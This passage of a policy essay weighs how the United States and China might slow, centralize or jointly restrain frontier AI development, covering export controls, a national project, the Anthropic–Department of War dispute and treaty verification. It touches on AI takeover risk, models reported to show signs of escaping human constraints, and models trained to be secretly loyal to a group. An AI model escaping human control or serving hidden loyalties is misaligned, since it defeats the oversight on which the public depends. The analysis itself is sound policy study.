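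### How much of the lead regulation would cost

If the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps to its current pace, a one-year pause would use up the whole lead. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up less than a third of it. A disclosure law like California's would use up almost none of it. Required tests before release would delay sales but not necessarily research.

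Johnson's warnings about regulation and about a moratorium therefore need different evidence. A seven-month lead is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against incident reporting or whistleblower protections.

China regulates AI too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that China is pursuing its own rules while the US Congress remains divided. Chinese companies have to register their models and control the models' political output, which also takes time. Beijing evidently thinks it can compete with some regulation, though it could quickly drop a safety rule if it began to fall behind.

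Some rules could even protect the American lead. If developers had to guard their models against theft, Chinese companies would have a harder time getting hold of them.

### Slowing China with export controls

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, largely with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The controls also cover many foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

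In the simple calculation, export controls lower China's chance of winning without requiring the United States to take more risk. Suppose the controls cut that chance by a third under both policies, from 10 to 6.7 percent if the United States races and from 30 to 20 percent if it slows. At v = 0.3, slowing is then worth 0.774 and racing 0.763, so the controls reverse the earlier result. This supports Amodei's combination of export controls abroad and required tests at home.

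Somala and Bye conclude that the export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The controls also left a large legal gap, because a Chinese company could train its models on Nvidia chips in another country without importing them.

The United States tried to close that gap with the rule of November 19, 2026, which requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. It matters who the sources were, because a Chinese company has a reason to exaggerate the damage when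 it is arguing against a rule, but not when it is reassuring investors. The rule is too new to have shown its effect.

Critics of export controls argue, with some justification, that the controls help Huawei improve by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Selling them Nvidia's chips would keep them dependent on an American supplier.

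But they would also train better models with those chips. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If selling China several years' worth of chips is acceptable, it is hard to see why safety rules that delay the United States by a few weeks would be too dangerous.

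### Whether China would slow down too

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, because its developers would have less to copy. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. They can also study published research or obtain secrets by hacking and recruiting. The further ahead American companies get, the more Chinese developers can learn from them.

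Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and make twelve months of progress a year, measured at today's pace. Chinese developers make eight months of progress a year through their own work and gain another four, half of the gap, by copying. That adds up to twelve months a year, so the gap stays the same.

In this example, if American progress slows to nine months' worth a year, Chinese progress also slows, from 12 months' worth in the first year to 10.5 in the second and 9.75 in the third. The American lead still shrinks over those three years, from eight months to less than three.

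Better security would change the result. If the United States slowed down and also stopped the copying completely, China would advance by only eight months a year and the American lead would grow by one month a year. So it matters whether companies use the extra time to protect their work. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

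Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying, but it can't be all of it, since a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for coding agents in 2026. Companies can't completely prevent distillation while they sell access to their models. The more Chinese developers can do by themselves, the more of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

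Chinese experts disagree about the dangers of AI, though several have publicly rejected a slowdown. Faisal relays a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published essays about slowing down. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold back AI because of "one concern or another".

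Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design limits or change their own goals. Many American supporters of regulation worry about the same systems. If a frontier model turned out to be able to change its own goals, Gao's position might justify strict limits on it.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs set the pace of AI development. Faisal reports that Gong would leave that to evidence and the market. But Gong also proposed, much as Amodei does, treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements for companies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set.

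Some of the strongest warnings have come from the Communist Party, whose theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in November 2026. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger.

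Other officials see talk of danger as a way to contain China. Faisal writes that in September the Foreign Ministry dismissed the American proposals for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to preserve American technological supremacy. The suspicion is understandable, because the United States is restricting China's access to chips while some of its leading companies ask everyone to slow down. If both countries agreed to advance at the same slower speed, the United States would stay ahead for longer. A Chinese official could believe the warnings in Qiushi and still refuse such an agreement.

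China's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing for a decisive advantage, because it might equally want economic growth or protection against American pressure. But its companies could overtake American ones whatever its leaders intend, and a Chinese government that took the lead might change its aims.

American officials are also not certain that the race rules out cooperation. A week after Bessent warned of a Chinese victory, Curi and Caputo reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026) that Bessent was open to discussing shared dangers with Beijing. Trump and Xi have since talked about AI. Nobody has tested how China would respond to a substantial American slowdown. Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has announced a delay, but Anthropic's delay was only about six weeks, too short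 to reveal much about Chinese policy.

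## Putting frontier AI under central state control

If the first country to build the most powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, its government may not want to leave development to private companies. Central state control takes many forms, several of which leave the companies privately owned. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the shared laboratory last because it involves several governments.

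| Form of control | Who owns the developer | Who directs research | Who decides how models are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with conditions | Private investors | The company | Company and government, by agreement |
| Security clearance and supervision | Private investors | The company, under inspection | The company, within limits |
| Compulsory powers | Private investors | The company, except for government orders | The government, for its own orders |
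| A single national project | Investors, the government or both | The government | The government |
| Full ownership | The government | Managers the government appoints | The government |
| A shared international laboratory | Member governments | A board they appoint | Member governments, by vote |

A government that buys AI under contract is a customer, and a company that dislikes its conditions can turn down the sale. Classified work brings closer supervision. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could also station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as it does at nuclear reactors. These inspectors would learn a great deal about a company's research but would not decide what research it does.

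The main power to compel companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make them fill government orders ahead of others. The Biden administration relied on it in 2023 when it ordered AI companies to report safety-test results. The act clearly covers products that a company already sells, but it is less clear that the government could use it to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

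Full ownership would be harder. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly seeking a combined valuation of about $3.4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year.

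A government can also buy part of a company. The Trump administration owns a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review treats that as a precedent for Trump's interest in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting such stakes. A more practical objection is that a government with shares in OpenAI would make money when OpenAI released a model, which would give it an incentive to judge the model safe.

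### The arguments for a national project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture that works like a defense program. He offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

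Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft alone would justify the project. A spy who copies a model's files gets the model without paying to develop it, and he doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. Under the project, researchers would have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms, and the government would guard the data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the general worry seems reasonable, given that Anthropic set out to fix 18,000 internal security issues in 2026.

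A national project would also end the race between American companies. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, five American teams and one Chinese team would run a 79 percent risk of disaster if no team knew any team's capability and enmity (how much teams dislike losing to each other) were 0.8. Merging the five American teams would cut the risk to 37.5 percent. But countries may dislike losing to each other more than companies do, and if enmity between the two remaining teams were 1, the risk would be 50 percent.

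Aschenbrenner compares AI to nuclear weapons. Private companies make parts for these weapons but may never possess a finished one, and he thinks nobody should want a chief executive to control something as powerful. He trusts elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the American government, because they have long done so. AI companies' special governance arrangements, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. This is a good argument against trusting companies, but generals' refusals would restrain a government much less if it had a drone army.

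He also thinks regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, when officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run. A national project would put someone in charge who could make that decision, but it would not give that person better evidence about whether the next model was safe.

MeriTalk reported that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission intended something milder than the government takeover the name suggests. Commission member Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies.

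Current advocates often care more about who benefits from AI than about China. Ackerman, who wants full nationalization, attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He unfairly presents this as permission to harm up to 50, but a threshold for blocking releases doesn't make smaller harms legal. In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig of DBS bank and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. The idea has some support on the right too. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

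### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds up

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, cites Aschenbrenner's figures that the project and the Apollo program each cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Investors had already committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Private investors are willing to pay for AI, whereas only a government would pay for a bomb in 1942, so the case for a national project has to rest on security and safety.

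A government project can hide its work from elected representatives and still fail to prevent theft, as the Manhattan Project did. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about it. Aschenbrenner would avoid repeating this by having the Senate confirm the officials in charge of an AI project. The Manhattan Project also failed to stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

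Nuclear technology was put to military use first, and the first large American nuclear power plant opened only in 1957. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow the same order, with companies selling civilian versions once the most dangerous period has passed. But AI already has a large civilian market. A national project would have to withhold better models from businesses that had come to expect them, or run a huge commercial service alongside its military work.

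The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is private ownership. No company made atomic bombs in 1942, so the government built its own plants and hired companies such as DuPont to run them. Today private companies employ the researchers and own the models and most of the chips. Aschenbrenner's other comparison, with Boeing, fits better because the government decided which bombers it wanted without owning the company. Boeing developed the B-29 with the military in a program that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from bombers to make the 707 airliner.

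Government control was not always fast, either. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. An American committee then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several regulated ones and concludes that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear but probably bad. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world could handle very advanced AI, published it as a rough research note.

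Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A single project would also lose the benefits of competition, which gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

Centralization could help or hurt the United States in its race with China, depending on how China responds. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China 31. If pooling all American chips shortens the American time to 18 months and China doesn't react, the lead grows from 7 months to 13, and the United States can spend the extra time on safety. But if China responds by centralizing and cuts its time by a fifth, it reaches AGI after about 25 months. The lead is then back to 7 months, and both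 countries reach AGI about six months sooner.

Forethought mentions other ways the American lead could shrink. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It might also provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. Even with a long lead, a project that politicians created to beat China might be hard to pause.

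Protection against theft is also less certain than Aschenbrenner suggests. If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing a model to spies in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. A single project with the same security would have a 5 percent chance. But spies would concentrate on it, and if that raised its risk above 23 percent, the advantage would disappear. Forethought adds that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect, and that the government could secure several companies instead.

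Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When several companies develop frontier AI, people outside any one company have the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. Companies also have to sell good models to keep up with their rivals, which spreads the benefits. A single project could keep its best models to itself, and it would work more closely with the president, whose attention is limited. It could also more easily train a model that appears to serve the public but is secretly loyal to one person or group. In the worst case, a small group could use such models to take permanent control of the country.

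The project's design could limit some of this power. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was powerful. Its leaders could stop selling good models whenever they chose, because a monopoly has no competitor to lose customers to.

Whether this trade-off favors centralizing depends partly on how dangerous misalignment is. Suppose centralizing would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth and raise the chance of a dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two are equally bad. Centralizing would then make things worse overall if the chance of a takeover started at 10 percent, because it would remove only two points, but it would be worth the risk at 40 percent, where it would remove eight. Forethought puts the risk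 from misalignment below 10 percent, so people who think the risk is much higher have reason to reject its conclusion.

Forethought disagrees with people who think the argument is pointless because centralization is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project could be profitable too. Regulators could also keep the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. A government that wants AI for defense can buy it from several contractors.

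Forethought's 2024 assumption that regulating several companies was fairly feasible now looks weaker, because two years later Congress still had not passed a law to do so. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which the central project does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then shares models almost as good as its best with private companies. This would preserve some competition, but the project would still control the most powerful models.

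### A shared international laboratory

Several governments could instead build AGI together, an idea Forethought explores in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The governments would check one another, because no one president could redirect the project alone.

Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance of democracies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain secretly pooled their nuclear research. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and the British had to build their own bomb.

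A shared AI laboratory would have the same weakness if one country hosted the data centers, since the host could lock out its partners. Members could spread the chips across several countries, but spies would then have more places to attack. Including China might reassure Beijing, while a laboratory for democracies alone would look to Beijing like a larger version of an American project.

### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

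In 2026 a dispute over a contract term tested how freely an AI company can refuse the US government. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

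According to the district court's order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

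Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor. The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views, and had acted without first giving the company a proper chance to respond. Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

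On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the department's other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind this label defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the military a function because it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions were irrelevant. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

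Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department had a legitimate concern, because a military can't easily plan around software if it fears that the maker will object to an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. But the department could have addressed this concern by buying from someone else. If a company that refuses a contract term can also lose its business with other military contractors, the government's power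 to contract starts to resemble a power to compel.

The dispute also supports Forethought's worry about concentrated power. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company with other customers, and it could afford to sue the government. The head of a national project who objected to mass surveillance could resign, but the government would keep the models.

It also suggests that some researchers would not want to work for such a project. Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors. Many others might not qualify, because security clearances normally require American citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. The Manhattan Project relied on foreign scientists, but they were fleeing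 a war and had no offers from rival companies.

### How far the United States and China have gone

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the chair of the Federal Trade Commission also has a leading role. The force coordinates the government's work on AI, but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

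A president can't give a task force legal powers that Congress has not granted, so this one depends on the powers its members already have. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deception, but the intelligence director has no similar authority over private business. The task force therefore relies mostly on companies' cooperation when it demands incident reports and sets deadlines for hiring auditors, though companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have reason to cooperate.

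A commentator in the Cairo Review expects the American government to increase its control in stages, first requiring information, then controlling some training and releases, and then directing secret development inside private companies. It would consider seizing a company only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. The military's dependence on AI could speed this up. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The agency relied on the company while another part of the government was trying to exclude it.

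China directs its AI industry more closely than the United States does, but it also has reasons to keep the companies private. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private business in the economy, and official plans emphasize pay, access to chips and researchers' freedom to change jobs. State-owned companies are building data centers and using AI across industry. A commentator in the Cairo Review sees no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. The danger is that Chinese officials could gradually interfere so much that the companies stop experimenting, while the US government could intervene late and improvise, as it did when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

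The United States and China can each mistake the other's measures for preparations for war. Chinese analysts read Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its military, while many American analysts assume that Beijing already effectively controls China's AI companies. An American national project would strengthen the Chinese suspicion and could lead Beijing to take over its own companies, especially if the project achieved a dangerous breakthrough while China still relied on private firms whose aims differed from the government's.

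## How rival states could restrain each other

A country that slows AI development alone risks losing its lead, and one that starts a national project may provoke its rival into starting one too. Two governments could avoid both problems by accepting the same limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, although each expected the other to cheat if it could.

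### What an agreement has to do

An agreement needs a limit that inspectors can measure. With access to a data center, they can estimate how many operations a training run used, but they can't measure whether an AI is dangerous. They also have to discover violations in time to respond. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aim to notice missing plutonium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a bomb in roughly that time.

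Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret AI project. A one-year project would escape discovery 54 percent of the time, but a five-year project would do so less than 5 percent of the time.

Cheating also has to be a bad bet. If a secret project succeeds with probability P, success is worth G and getting caught costs L, cheating pays when

PG > (1 − P)L.

If G is 10 and L is 1, cheating is worthwhile when P is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The one-year project would then be worth trying, but the five-year project would not.

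A cheating country's loss, L, depends on how the other country responds. If the other country merely resumes its AI development, the cheater keeps its head start and loses very little. An agreement therefore needs sanctions or some way to undo the cheater's progress.

### What inspectors could check and what they could miss

Most proposals limit AI through compute, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

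Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Chips already in use are harder to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks investigators could locate 98.5 percent of them, mainly by finding large data centers and tracing customer records.

The missing 1.5 percent could still be enough for a large training run. If a country had the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, 1.5 percent would be 45,000. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that.

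Power use reveals the largest sites, which consume as much electricity as a city and release heat that satellites can detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining satellite images with other methods. But 45,000 H100 chips need only about 60 megawatts, no more than a steel mill might use. Power readings also don't show whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers.

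Inspectors inside a data center could check how a company uses its chips, but they might also learn commercial or military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing single-purpose devices in data centers to do this checking. It concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The devices wouldn't help with data centers that inspectors didn't know about.

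Staff could reveal secret research that needs few chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. But people who tell the truth risk punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison after exposing Israel's nuclear weapons program in 1986. And as AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project.

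### Why better algorithms make cheating easier

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored data centers. Those chips would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 operations. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen to a third each year, according to the estimate they use. After four more years at that rate, a model with the same abilities would take 81 times less compute, and the 16 chips could train it in about three weeks.

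As training needs less compute, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The other checks would weaken too, because fewer chips use less power and a smaller team can run them. The required compute can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, almost two years' worth of ordinary progress. An agreement that limits only chips will become outdated unless it also restricts research.

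### Three designs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead let the United States and China advance together under supervision. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centers the two countries can build.

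| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Power cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and AI research | How capable models may become | New data center capacity |
| Main checks | Chip tracking, monitored data centers, interviews | Chip tracking, audits of data centers | Satellite images, chip counts, inspections |
| How long it would last | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 | Not specified |
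| How AI could still improve | Secret research | Permitted progress, hidden chips | Better chips and algorithms |

The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centers. The limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

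The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms could make the limit useless. Scher and colleagues don't like restricting research but see no alternative. The ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea without a data center. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty.

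The treaty may already be too late, because it mainly controls how developers train models and so has to start before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed suggests there isn't much time left. Scher and colleagues concede that once such models exist, governments would also have to control their use, which would take more intrusive measures.

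In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan accepts more AI progress in return for a deal that both countries might want to keep. Each country audits the other's data centers, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use models at that level to work on safety.

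The plan has a time limit because its designers expect agreements to break down. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal less than three years after signing it. Hidden chips are another reason to finish on time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It could train a model like today's much sooner, but overtaking the supervised projects would require far more compute for experiments.

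If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would each want to be able to reverse the other's gains. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that would let each country disable the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war, though the host countries might object. Installing the verification hardware would be comparatively easy and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

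The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of victory is above 9 percent. The deal would also slow America down, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would therefore gain by cheating even if its secret project failed. China would get the same benefit by obeying the deal, so it is a reason to sign rather than to cheat.

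A cap on data center power would be much simpler to negotiate and check, and it could greatly slow the growth of compute. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, or increased about 256-fold every four years. If a country could add no power but chips became twice as efficient every two years, replacing its chips would increase its compute only fourfold in four years.

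Under a cap on the power AI chips use, a company could still move chips from serving customers to research, and algorithms would keep improving. Nuclear arms control had a similar weakness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and both then put more warheads on their missiles. An equal cap for both countries would also favor the United States, whose chips do more computing per watt, so China would probably ask for a higher cap.

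### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament.

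In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because American protection also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb. The treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

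An AI agreement could offer a similar exchange. Under Plan A, other countries would get data centers, access to the supervised models and a share of the wealth those models created. The Continuations post proposes letting countries that are far behind build more data centers than the leaders. Sharing AI could be safer than sharing reactors, because people can use a model on a monitored server without getting the files they would need to copy or retrain it.

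The post also argues that inspectors would find AI easier to monitor than nuclear material, since the largest data centers are visible from space and few companies make the chips. That is true of large sites, but the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The NPT also placed the fewest limits on the strongest countries, while an AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China first, along with companies that earn billions of dollars from the technology.

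### Deterring a rival with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seems close to a decisive advantage, and they think fear of sabotage will discourage such projects. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

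Sabotage could start with spies secretly spoiling a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on a data center's power supply and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make clear what would provoke each step and to build data centers away from cities. This approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't require trust, or a law that Congress or Beijing might refuse to pass.

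A threat to attack a rival's AI project is less likely to work if the attack could start a war. Suppose a country believes its rival's project has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and that success would do the country 100 units of harm. Attacking would do the country 5 units of harm and have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, so it would prevent 10 units of harm on average. If the attack also carries a 10 percent risk of a war that would do 100 units of harm, its expected harm rises to 15 units. The country then shouldn't attack, and a rival that knows this can ignore the threat.

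If the risk of war is only 2 percent, the expected loss from attacking is 7, and the attack becomes worthwhile. But if a project has a 20 percent chance of success, four out of five such attacks would hit projects that were going to fail anyway. The threat of attack is therefore most believable when countries would also attack too readily.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can photograph a new data center but may miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary progress for one. The same year, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everyone recognizes a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a country could cross a rival's red line gradually without any one step seeming worth a war.

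Past sabotage has usually delayed programs rather than stopped them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq expanded its secret weapons work afterward. An attack on a data center would also leave the researchers and any copies of the model unharmed. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if AI were improving very fast. But countries that feared attack would hide and disperse their chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

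### What governments have agreed so far

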